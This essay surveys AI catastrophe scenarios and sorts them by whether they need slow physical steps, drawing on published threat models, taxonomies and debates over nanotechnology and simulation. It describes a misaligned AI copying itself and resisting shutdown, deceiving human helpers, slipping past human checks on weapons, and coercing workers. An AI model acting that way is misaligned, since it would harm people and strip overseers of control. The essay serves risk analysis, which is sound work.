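# Which AI catastrophe scenarios depend on slow physical-world steps, and which do not

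## What is a physical feedback loop, and why does it matter for AI catastrophe?

Researchers have described many ways in which a highly capable AI system could cause a global catastrophe. In some of these scenarios, the system must first develop something new, such as a weapon or a kind of factory, so it has to run experiments, make equipment and wait for people to cooperate. In others, it acts almost entirely through computers or takes control of existing weapons and organisations. These scenarios could unfold at very different speeds, because greater intelligence doesn't make cells in an experiment grow faster, while a program can run, fail and run again within seconds. Researchers have long asked how much the slow steps would hold back a dangerous AI system, and the question is still open.

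A *threat model* describes what could cause a particular harm, by what steps, and which safeguards would have to fail, in enough detail to check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several in which humans lose control of AI, including Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI would probably lead to that outcome unless developers take specific countermeasures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that the UK government commissioned, lists the lack of detailed threat modelling among the key gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

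The relevant threat models involve a *misaligned system*, an AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system need not be conscious or hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action can be useful for a task even when none of them is the goal, though whether a given system would seek them depends on its design and the limits around it. In misuse, by contrast, a person with harmful aims directs a system that may be working as its makers intended. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), "loss of control" usually refers to a *takeover* by capable, misaligned AI, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not humans survive.

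"Catastrophe" needs pinning down too. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent endpoints:

- *Extinction* means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. An event that killed billions would fall short of it.
- *Irreversible collapse* means that people may survive but have lost for good the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse that lasted for centuries would not qualify if recovery were still possible.
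- *Permanent disempowerment* means that people have lost all meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with any realistic way of getting it back. They might be numerous and prosperous, and no disaster need have come first, since people could hand over one decision after another until nothing important was left in their hands.

The endpoints can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Extinction is the hardest to argue for. People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked every global institution would still need a further means of killing the survivors. The amount of physical work a scenario requires therefore depends partly on which endpoint it is supposed to reach.

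### The loop and its delays

An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, typically works in a cycle: it assesses the situation, acts, observes the result and reassesses. If the action is running code, the cycle may take seconds. A *physical-world feedback loop* is a cycle in which nobody can correct the plan until something has happened to matter or people and the result is known.

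Engineers already work differently depending on how easily they can experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, compare software engineers with the builders of space probes in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Software engineers experiment constantly because changing a program takes little effort. They write something that doesn't quite work and then fix the most broken parts. The builders of a space probe can't work this way, so they spend a long time getting the machine exactly right before launch. They also fit it with general-purpose instruments so that a new experiment won't require a new spacecraft.

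*Experimental latency* is the time spent waiting to find out what works. In a drug trial, for example, doctors give patients the drug and then have to wait for the patients' bodies to respond. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discusses these delays in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on the possible benefits of AI. According to Amodei, cell cultures and chemical reactions can take days or weeks, animal experiments months or more, and human experiments often years, or decades for studies of long-term outcomes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, notes that clinical trials would take years even if an AI agent could design the perfect drug in seconds.

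*Manufacturing latency* is the delay that comes from building things. Before a new factory can make its first product, the company has to find land, connect power, train staff, and order machines from factories that already have other orders to fill. The first products are often faulty, so engineers then have to alter the production line.

*Social latency* is the delay in getting people or institutions to act. Somebody can draft a law in an afternoon, but legislators still have to debate, amend and vote on it, and officials and companies need time to prepare before it takes effect. Amodei mentions nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that worked well enough but had much less impact than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears. A *chokepoint* is a step that nobody can pass without a separate approval or some scarce good.

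Real projects combine these delays. In a drug trial, researchers need an ethics committee's approval and a manufactured batch of the drug before they can treat patients and wait for the results.

### How the delays add up

The delay from a physical feedback loop depends on test latency and serial depth. *Test latency* is the time from deciding on a test to having its result, whatever the reason for the wait. *Serial depth* is the number of rounds that must happen in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. Twenty experiments have a serial depth of one if they can all run at the same time, and twenty if each needs the result of the one before. Amodei thinks many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent enough to pursue at the same time. He also says that experiments within a project often have to run in sequence, so the project may have a minimum duration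 that more intelligence can't reduce.

The basic sum is:

total time = number of serial rounds × (thinking time + test latency)

Suppose a team needs twenty rounds to get a device working, and each round takes ten days of thought and twenty days of testing. The project takes 20 × (10 + 20) = 600 days.

If an AI system that thinks 1,000 times faster replaces the team, ten days of thought shrink to about 14 minutes, or 0.01 days, but the tests take as long as before. The project still takes 20 × (0.01 + 20), or about 400 days, nearly all of them spent on testing.

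Finally, if the fast thinker's tests each take one minute, as they might if the device were a computer program, the total is 20 × (14.4 + 1) = 308 minutes, a little over five hours. The human team would need about 200 days with one-minute tests, so thinking a thousand times faster makes the project nearly a thousand times as fast, compared with only one and a half times as fast when each test takes twenty days.

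People on both sides accept this arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent traveling to the shop and back by horse. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but picking out groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

This crude calculation assumes that every round takes equally long and that the planner sits idle during each test, when it could be preparing for several possible results. Its more important weakness is that it treats the number of rounds as fixed. If the fast thinker could get the device working in two rounds of twenty-day tests instead of twenty rounds, the project would take 40 days. If it could get the design right without tests, the project would take only as long as building the device.

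### What the two sides disagree about

The dispute is mainly about that number of rounds and the length of each test. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results, but they expect a sufficiently capable one to need few trials. It could learn more from existing data, find a quicker test, run many tests at once, or sometimes skip a test by building for every likely answer. They conclude that the constraint is "likely to be a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem". Yudkowsky has made a much stronger claim elsewhere, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal calls that passage wrong or at least misleading, and the same doubt applies to Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that emails DNA orders to a laboratory.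 The opposing view is that physical processes limit the pace, because a mind's skill at choosing tests doesn't shorten the time a chosen test takes. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models the problem this way. Amodei rejects both extremes. He expects limits other than intelligence to hold AI back heavily at first, but he also expects AI to find ways around many of them over time.

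The dispute has lasted partly because few people have done the calculations for particular technologies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, makes this complaint in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It splits the usual argument for rapid upheaval in two. The first half is that AI systems will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second half is that a large enough number of such systems could produce molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate how hard those things are to make. Epoch AI proposes picking one technology, stating exactly what the AI systems can do and what equipment they control, and working out how long making it would take.

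Physical limits come up repeatedly when people explain why they doubt the faster scenarios. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the arguments about AI from nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. It then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the root of each disagreement, a point of conflict that would remain even if the pair settled all the others. Causal beliefs made up 40% of the roots, forecasts 26% and values only 11%. In one pair, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could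 recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues also catalogued the reasons on each side. On the question of how quickly decisive AI capability could emerge, the optimists' list has eight entries, which between them cover 21 separate chains of reasoning. Five of the eight rest on physical or practical limits:

- The computing infrastructure for such systems takes years to build.
- Improving one part of a complex system creates a bottleneck in another part.
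- The Earth lacks the energy and materials for runaway growth.
- AI would die out if civilisation fell, because it would not yet be *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems plus machines that could maintain and multiply themselves with all humans gone.
- AI gives would-be makers of biological weapons no real *uplift*, which is the improvement in how well people do a task with AI compared with ordinary resources such as the internet. The work needs real-world expertise, much of it presumably *tacit knowledge*, the kind of skill that people hold by practice and find hard to write down.

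Those five entries account for only six of the 21 chains, though, and four of the entries come from a single speaker each. The most common reason, with ten chains, is that current AI shows no credible near-term path to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field). That claim concerns how fast AI will improve and has little bearing on how long a very capable system would have to wait for its results. Physical limits are therefore a recurring but minority reason for doubt, at least among podcast guests, who are not a representative sample of experts. The extraction looks reliable, since two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, but the counts don't measure whether the reasons are good.

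### What depends on the answer

The first thing at stake is how much warning people get. Forecasters call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence *takeoff*, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two views of it. In the first, AI that automates AI research compresses years of progress into months or weeks, possibly faster than governments can follow, even if the wider economy changes slowly. In the second, shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight stretch the transition to a decade or more, and weaker systems transform the world first, which gives people some notice. Critics of the second view reply that highly capable systems could get around the apparent bottlenecks. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even once a dangerous system exists, some pathways to catastrophe allow time for people to intervene, while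 others could do their damage before any response is possible. In the worked example, the difference is between 400 days and five hours.

The type of scenario also affects where people should look for warning signs. A *physical-loop scenario* is a route to catastrophe that cannot succeed without repeated real-world trials or new manufacturing. It involves equipment orders, deliveries, building work and hiring, so a supplier, an inspector or a suspicious employee might notice it. In a *software-speed scenario*, all the trials and decisive actions run on computers, and the traces are in server logs and access records. A *mixed scenario* starts on computers and ends in a few physical or social steps. Those steps may use an *existing actuator*, which is a weapon, network, machine or organisation already in place that does great harm if wrongly commanded. An inspector who watches laboratories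 and building sites would see no sign of such an attack until a person or an AI gave the command.

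## Which catastrophe scenarios need such loops and which do not?

Lists of possible AI catastrophes often mix very fast and very slow routes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions a rogue AI that copies itself and resists shutdown, AI-developed biological or chemical weapons, a massive cyberattack on infrastructure, a ruinous centralisation of power, and AI that helps build ever stronger versions of itself. An AI could copy itself about as fast as a network can move the files, but making a new biological or chemical weapon takes longer.

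Four questions help to tell such scenarios apart:

1. *What must the AI learn that nobody yet knows?* A fact in a textbook costs no experiments. The behaviour of an untried device usually does, unless the AI can work it out by reasoning. Tacit knowledge lies in between, because somebody has it but the AI's helpers may need practice to acquire it.
2. *What must it build that does not yet exist?* This could be a single batch of material or a whole industry.
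3. *Whose cooperation does it need?* The answer includes people who don't know what they are helping with, and people who only have to refrain from objecting.
4. *How many rounds must come in sequence?* This is the scenario's serial depth, and the length of each round matters as much as the number.

Together, the answers show whether a scenario is software-speed, mixed or physical-loop.

Whether a scenario needs such loops depends partly on how bad the outcome has to be. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts a risk as catastrophic if it threatens widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The table below uses that definition, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements. They assume an AI that outthinks human experts but starts with today's machines, weapons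 and institutions.

| Scenario | To learn | To build | Cooperation | Rounds in sequence | Class | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion and self-copying | Undiscovered software flaws | Nothing | None, if nobody notices | Many, of seconds to hours | Software-speed | Getting into well-defended networks |
| Runaway AI research | Better ways to train AI | Nothing, unless software gains run out | Whoever controls the chips | Many, of up to about three months | Software-speed, or physical-loop if it needs new chip factories | Training each new model |
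| Attack on infrastructure | How particular plants respond | Nothing | None, or a few insiders | Few | Mixed | Keeping services down while crews repair them |
| Mass persuasion | What moves particular audiences | Nothing | Very many people | Several, of hours to years | Mixed | Waiting for people and institutions to act |
| Seizing existing weapons or command authority | Ways past the safeguards | Nothing | Operators and officers, unless machines have replaced them | One or a few | Mixed | Getting past human checks |
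| Known pathogen | Nothing new to science, but practical skill | A supply of the agent | A few skilled people | A few, of days to weeks | Mixed with skilled helpers, physical-loop without them | Laboratory work |
| New pathogen | How an untried organism behaves | The organism | Laboratory staff and suppliers | Probably many, of days to months | Physical-loop | Testing |
| Robot-based takeover | How to make robots that can do most human work | Robots in huge numbers, and their factories | Investors, suppliers and governments, at least at first | Many, of months to years | Physical-loop | Building factories |
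| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Whether it can work, and how | Machines unlike any that exist | Laboratories, at least at first | Unknown | Physical-loop | Getting a first working device |

### What each scenario has to wait for

Only the first two scenarios can run wholly on computers, and neither would kill anybody by itself. An AI that had copied itself onto thousands of servers, or made itself far more capable, would still need one of the other routes to kill people. Chin notes that a cyberattack can be entirely digital, and in theory need no human involvement, but that the harm depends on the target.

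Runaway AI research is really three scenarios with different delays. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops by which AI could speed up its own development:

- In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and other software improvements. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, although smaller adjustments to an existing model take much less.
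- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips for existing factories to make. Putting a new technology into production and printing a useful stock of chips takes many months.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, each of which takes years.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far each loop could go before it reached physical limits. They measure this in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software. The software loop could multiply effective compute by about 10 trillion, chip technology by a further million, and chip production by a further 100,000 without expanding beyond Earth. Counted in factors of ten, over half of the possible growth is in the software loop, which also has the shortest delay. But they give this loop, the fastest of the three, only about even odds of sustaining accelerating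 progress alone. The odds rise to about 75% with chip technology and 90% with all three loops, if regulation and other human bottlenecks don't interfere.

An attack on infrastructure may take minutes to launch, but a blackout that engineers fix by the evening is not a catastrophe in Chin's sense. Sienicki and Sienicki describe two ways a failure could become much larger. Several services may share a weakness and fail under the same conditions, or one service may bring down others that depend on it. In both cases the damage depends on how long the disruption lasts and what alternatives people have, so the attacker would have to cause catastrophic harm before crews restore service.

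Mass persuasion is hard to classify in this scheme because all its trials involve people. But an AI could test a message online and get results within hours, and it might accomplish a lot with methods that advertisers and propagandists already know. Elections and legislation take much longer, so the label "mixed" depends on the AI not needing many rounds of either.

The two pathogen scenarios differ mainly in the answer to the first question. An attacker who uses a known pathogen doesn't have to discover what it does to people. For the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, Chin reports that investigators blamed someone who already had the expertise and highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. The letters killed five people and infected 17 others, so even an expert with a known agent may fall far short of a catastrophe. The designer of a new pathogen also has to test whether it behaves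 as intended, and the speed of biological processes limits how quickly those tests can be done. An epidemic also takes time to spread, which may give doctors and governments time to respond, but that delay comes after the attacker has done everything the attack requires.

The robot and nanotechnology scenarios both need physical loops, but for different reasons. Engineers already make robots, so much of the delay would come from improving them and building enough factories. Nobody has made the kind of self-replicating machine that the nanotechnology scenario requires, and nobody knows how many experiments it would take. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superhuman mind would need few trials, which matters most for this scenario. If they are right, the entry "unknown" could turn out to be a small number, though the AI would still have to get the first device made.

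### Why the class depends on the endpoint

A more demanding endpoint can change a scenario's class. An AI might need no new technology to cripple a power grid, since the control computers and the machinery are already in place. To cause an irreversible collapse this way, it would have to defeat every attempt to rebuild. To cause extinction, it would also have to kill people who never depended on the grid. If it meant to outlast them, it would need machines to do the work of the people who run its power stations and replace its broken servers, and that requirement turns a mixed scenario into a physical-loop one.

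Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, describes an attempt to work through the extinction case in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team didn't ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. They started from the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove it wrong with three kinds of disaster:

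- *Nuclear war.* Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the team thinks some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- *Pandemics.* A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still considers this a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
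- *Climate change.* Ordinary warming would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, which is less than the mass of plastic that people produce in a year. The AI would have to organise that production without international monitors stopping it.

Seizing existing weapons could cause a catastrophe quickly, but it probably wouldn't cause extinction. The climate route could cause extinction, but it needs industrial production on an enormous scale. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade humans to help while it hid its actions, and the ability to keep operating without humans. The last is necessary because someone or something would have to complete the extinction after society began to collapse.

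Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI with secure control could take as long as it liked to kill the survivors, and that past genocides show this doesn't require advanced technology. This is a good objection about timing, because the time available for prevention ends when humans irreversibly lose control, even if the last of them die decades later. But it assumes that the AI's control is secure. Until machines can replace human workers, an AI ruler depends on people to keep its hardware running, and those people could stop. It might keep them working through threats, payment or deception. A takeover could therefore come well before the AI is self-sufficient, but this would be a mixed scenario, since it depends on the obedience of a great many people.

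Permanent disempowerment needs the least new hardware of the three endpoints, since people could hand over authority themselves. It may still be slow, because it depends on how quickly institutions adopt new systems, and the loss of authority has to become permanent.

### Three hard cases

Some mixed scenarios could be almost as fast as software-speed ones because they use machinery that is already in place. Chin cites Stuxnet, a 2010 computer worm that reportedly damaged and disabled 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The attackers didn't have to build the centrifuges or carry them to the target. The speed of an attack on existing machinery depends largely on what stands between the AI's output and the machine.

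*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's *affordances*, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its *permissions*, the authorisations it has to use them. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction between recommending an action and executing it, since permission to act directly can remove the chance for someone to review the action first. An AI that can fire a weapon by software command only has to send the command, whereas it would have to deceive or replace an officer whose agreement was required. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, RAND's full study similarly concluded that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if it had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

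Military scenarios differ in whether they require new manufacturing. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, examines swarms of autonomous weapons and the use of AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems. Swarms could threaten the world only after manufacturers had produced the weapons in very large numbers. Nuclear arsenals already exist, and the paper outlines six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely. An AI would not have to seize anything for this to happen. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automated systems, incomplete information and pressure to respond could produce an escalation that no AI decided to start.

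An AI without robots could pay, trick or persuade people to do physical work for it. That answers the objection that AI has no body, and it removes the need to build robots first. But it doesn't reduce the number of tests. If a new pathogen takes twenty rounds of experiments, it takes twenty with human helpers too, and the AI also has to recruit them, explain the work and keep them from growing suspicious. Human help can therefore make a known-pathogen scenario mixed, if the helpers are skilled enough to succeed in a few attempts, but it leaves a new pathogen in the physical-loop class. It also suits extinction scenarios poorly, because the helpers would be among the victims and the AI would lose its workers before it had finished.

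In some catastrophe scenarios, humans have already automated the slow physical step. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes two examples among its stories of how all or almost all humans could die. In one, rival states deploy many millions of drones and gradually hand control of them to AI, because human operators can't coordinate fleets that large. Leaders then program "red lines" into the drones to look tough. One border violation triggers an automatic response that crosses another red line, and the fighting escalates into a global war. In the other, robot fleets have taken over mining and manufacturing by 2029, and a company under attack from governments uses its robots to set up a secret biological weapons programme.

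The manufacturing in these stories takes years, but people do it openly and for their own reasons, long before the killing starts. The drone war is a physical-loop scenario if we count from today, but it could take very little time once the fleets are in place. The stories are fiction and aren't evidence of how likely such a build-up is, but they illustrate a weakness in any fixed table, which is that a scenario's class can change when somebody automates a factory, a laboratory or a chain of command.

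Something similar happened in finance in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one large sell order set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. US share indices fell, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value, and rebounded, all in less than half an hour. Chin points out that the collapse took minutes but followed a years-long move to automated trading.

### Do published taxonomies record time or physical dependence?

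Most published taxonomies of AI risk sort scenarios by who causes the harm, whether anyone intends it, or how bad it is. The largest collection, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), holds 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks in its March 2026 version. Its "timing" field records only whether a risk occurs before or after developers deploy the AI. One subdomain covers cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm, so malware and a new biological weapon fall under the same heading.

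Critch and Tsimerman sort scenarios into five categories by who intended the deaths: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. Their stories include years of robot-building, but they don't use this to classify them. Stix and colleagues place 12 loss-of-control scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Persistence means how hard the harm is to interrupt once it is under way, not how long it takes to arrange. They note that the two definitions with the broadest expert backing, in the International AI Safety Report and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, differ in their expected timelines. Stix and colleagues also consider an AI's affordances and permissions, which are close to the question of which actuators already exist, but they use these to plan safeguards and not to sort the scenarios.

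Chin's scheme has seven dimensions: intent, competency, entity, polarity (one AI or many), linearity, reach and order (direct or knock-on effects). None of them covers time or physical dependence, so cyberattacks get the same entries as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on every dimension except "entity", which is humans for the weapons and variable for cyberattacks. A few of the other schemes Chin surveys do mention time. One includes the timeframe of a harm, and the EU code lists "high velocity" among the features of a systemic risk. But a weapon that took ten years to develop could still do its damage quickly, so that feature can't separate the scenarios in the table.

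Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* sorts eight weapons technologies by when it expects each danger to arise, not by how long an attack would take to prepare. It classes biological weapons and cyberattacks as the near-term risks, autonomous drones among the intermediate ones, and nanoweapons among the long-term ones. The closest published match to the four questions is by Davidson and colleagues, who separate their loops by delay and by the need for physical work but cover only the growth of AI itself.

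Pathway models trace a risk step by step from its source to the harm, so they should be better at recording delays. Chin drew up six because accounts of AI catastrophe seldom include concrete steps. He finds this gap widest for sudden takeover, where arguments typically don't spell out the physical pathway. The podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues collected have the same gap. In the most developed pessimistic chain, which they found 14 times among 12 speakers, AI becomes vastly more capable, has goals that leave no place for humans, and causes extinction or catastrophic harm. The summary of this chain includes no experiment, factory or weapon, though the speakers may have said more in the interviews.

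Chin's own model of a sudden takeover borrows from a fictional scenario. It begins with a superintelligent AI, which creates biological weapons and builds drones, and ends in human extinction. Nearly all the physical work is in the middle step, but Chin gives no duration for it. Chin explains that people who worry about this scenario mostly want to prevent the first step, by not building superintelligence or by aligning it, so they have had little reason to work out the middle one.

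## Can reasoning and simulation replace experiments?

A physical-loop scenario could be much faster if the AI could get its designs right without trials. The standard test case is *molecular nanotechnology*, which means building machines atom by atom or molecule by molecule. The engineer Eric Drexler analysed such machines in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss his work in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another online supplement to their 2025 book, and conclude that a superintelligence with this technology could make tiny factories that double in number every hour.

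Nobody has built a microscopic machine that can copy itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that something like it must be possible because similar things exist in nature. Algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day, and they contain ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins from genetic instructions. Algae are good evidence that very small machines can copy themselves, but they don't show how many attempts a designer would need to make a new kind.

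### The emailed-DNA scenario

The best-known nanotechnology takeover scenario comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins. The proteins assemble themselves into a tiny factory, which builds more capable machines. Those machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well.

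He had told a similar story in *That Alien Message* (2008), with humans in the role of the AI. Humanity lives inside a simulation run by slow and rather dim aliens. The humans solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding by calculation, send designs to alien laboratories and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials. The plan succeeds three days after the first conversation in the aliens' time, but half a billion years pass for the humans, who spend nearly all of them thinking.

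Even a plan that worked the first time would take weeks. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes three to six weeks to get from a protein design to a measurement of whether the protein sticks to its target. At that pace, twenty rounds in sequence would take 14 to 28 months. If the first mixture did nothing, the AI could order another, but every retry would add weeks and give the helper another chance to become curious.

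In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that nanotechnology can be developed mostly by thinking, and that the testing phase wouldn't have to be very long. They add that this guess isn't critical to their book's argument, and they left atomically precise manufacturing out of the book's takeover story. If they are wrong about nanotechnology, people would have more warning of a catastrophe that depends on it, but the other routes to catastrophe would be unaffected.

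### Can an AI learn more from existing data?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman mind to learn more from existing data and to run many tests at once. A short answer written for newcomers, *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?*, gives the same two reasons to expect few slow tests and adds three more: simulations can replace many experiments, tests on very small things can be very quick, and an AI could survey all possible technologies and choose the one that needs the least experimentation.

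Yudkowsky made the argument about data in *That Alien Message*, where he also described the theoretical limit. The answer to one yes-or-no question, which is one bit of data, can be expected to eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. So *n* perfectly chosen questions can pick out one possibility from 2ⁿ equally likely ones. *Protein engineering*, a 2026 status report, puts the number of possible protein sequences 100 units long at about 10¹³⁰, or roughly 2⁴³², so about 432 ideal answers would be enough to single out any one of them. Real laboratories are far less efficient than this, so a better reasoner has plenty of room to improve on them.

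The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* uses Einstein as its example. Astronomers waited years for the 1919 solar eclipse to test general relativity on new data, but the wait delayed very little science. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, and careful thinkers could tell from this that Einstein was right.

Relativity is a favourable case, though, because it is a compact law and the Mercury observations happened to bear directly on it. *That Alien Message* itself states that a bit must be correlated with a quantity to carry information about it. A designer of nanomachines would need to know how thousands of particular surfaces and joints behave, and existing data may have little bearing on many of them.

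*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, develops this objection by comparing nanomachines to electronics. An experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already studied every chip on the board and published how it behaves. No such catalogue exists for the parts of a nanomachine, so somebody would have to make and measure them. According to the post, an AI could infer much more than people do from the same data, but "it cannot do so from no data".

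### Why can't a computer simulate everything?

Physicists already know the laws that govern atoms under ordinary conditions. An AI could therefore calculate, in principle, how any nanomachine would behave, but the amount of calculation required makes this difficult.

Electrons repel one another, so a physicist can't calculate each one's likely position separately and then combine the results. An exact quantum description has to assign a number to every possible combination of positions. On a very coarse grid of 1,000 points, ten in each direction, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers and describing two takes a million. The ten electrons of a single water molecule take 10³⁰. Three water molecules take 10⁹⁰, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Symmetries between electrons reduce these figures a good deal, but the growth remains exponential.

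Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks how densely electrons fill each point in space and ignores the individual combinations of electron positions. Its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, while that of some more accurate methods grows with the seventh power. If both kinds of calculation took one minute for 100 electrons, 1,000 electrons would take about 17 hours with the faster method and 19 years with the more accurate one.

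The method that needs less computation has a term in its equations for the subtler interactions between electrons, and nobody knows that term's exact formula. Researchers use approximate formulas instead, and several popular ones contain constants that their inventors adjusted until the results matched laboratory measurements. Others come from theory alone, but chemists still compare them with experiments to find out which materials they give wrong results for. Much of the reliability of simulation comes from earlier tests on similar substances, and it is least certain for substances that nobody has made.

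Defenders of the fast scenario reply that an AI wouldn't need exact answers. A commenter on *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* points out that it could check a method that takes little computing power against one that takes more, or against the many measurements on the internet. It could simulate a few basic parts in great detail and treat them as known components, much as chip designers do with transistors. It might also invent better algorithms, as human researchers keep doing. Another commenter adds that engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them, by making them stronger than necessary.

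Simulation can still be useful even though the mathematics rules out exact solutions for large systems, because it doesn't rule out approximations that are good enough for a carefully chosen design. Whether the design works also depends on how errors combine across many new parts. If a machine needs 20 parts to work and each has a 90% chance of working, the machine has only a 12% chance. If the designer includes three alternatives for every part, and only one of the three has to work, the chance rises to 98%. But this assumes that the alternatives fail for unrelated reasons. Three parts designed with the same faulty simulation may all fail together, and a physical test is often the simplest way to find that out.

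A real attempt at nanotechnology ran into problems of this kind. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build diamond structures by pressing molecules into place with a fine tip. Its theorists simulated a tip that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The best version failed four times out of five in one set of simulations, but succeeded every time in a later, more detailed one. An experiment could have shown which was right, but the project never got that far. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham spent ten months trying to see the atoms on a diamond surface and obtained only a few poor images. Good diamond surfaces took a lot of work to prepare, and whenever the microscope's tip lost its atomic sharpness, the researchers had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. They switched to silicon,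 which was much easier to work with.

This project was small and had less money than its founders wanted, so it can't show what a superintelligence would achieve. An AI could also read about these failures and avoid diamond. But the calculations had focused on the chemical reaction, and the work stopped at a practical problem that came before the reaction.

### Would small, parallel tests be quick?

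Molecules move fast. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. But the event under study may be a tiny part of a test. The Nottingham group spent its months preparing surfaces and tips, so a faster reaction would not have helped.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI could build better equipment for itself, such as a bacterium that responds to radio signals and carries out instructions much faster than human laboratory staff. That could make later rounds of experiments very quick, but human staff would first have to develop the bacterium, with the usual delays.

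Cutts and colleagues, most of them at Google, provide some of the best evidence on how far parallel tests can go. They worked with *aptamers*, short strands of DNA that stick to a chosen protein. AI agents designed about 1,000 candidates per round, a laboratory made and tested them all together, and the agents used the results to design the next batch. Each round took about ten days, including the time to make and deliver the DNA. There were two target proteins, and the percentage of new designs that stuck to the right one changed as follows:

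| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0% | 26.0% | 42.1% |
| Myoglobin | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |

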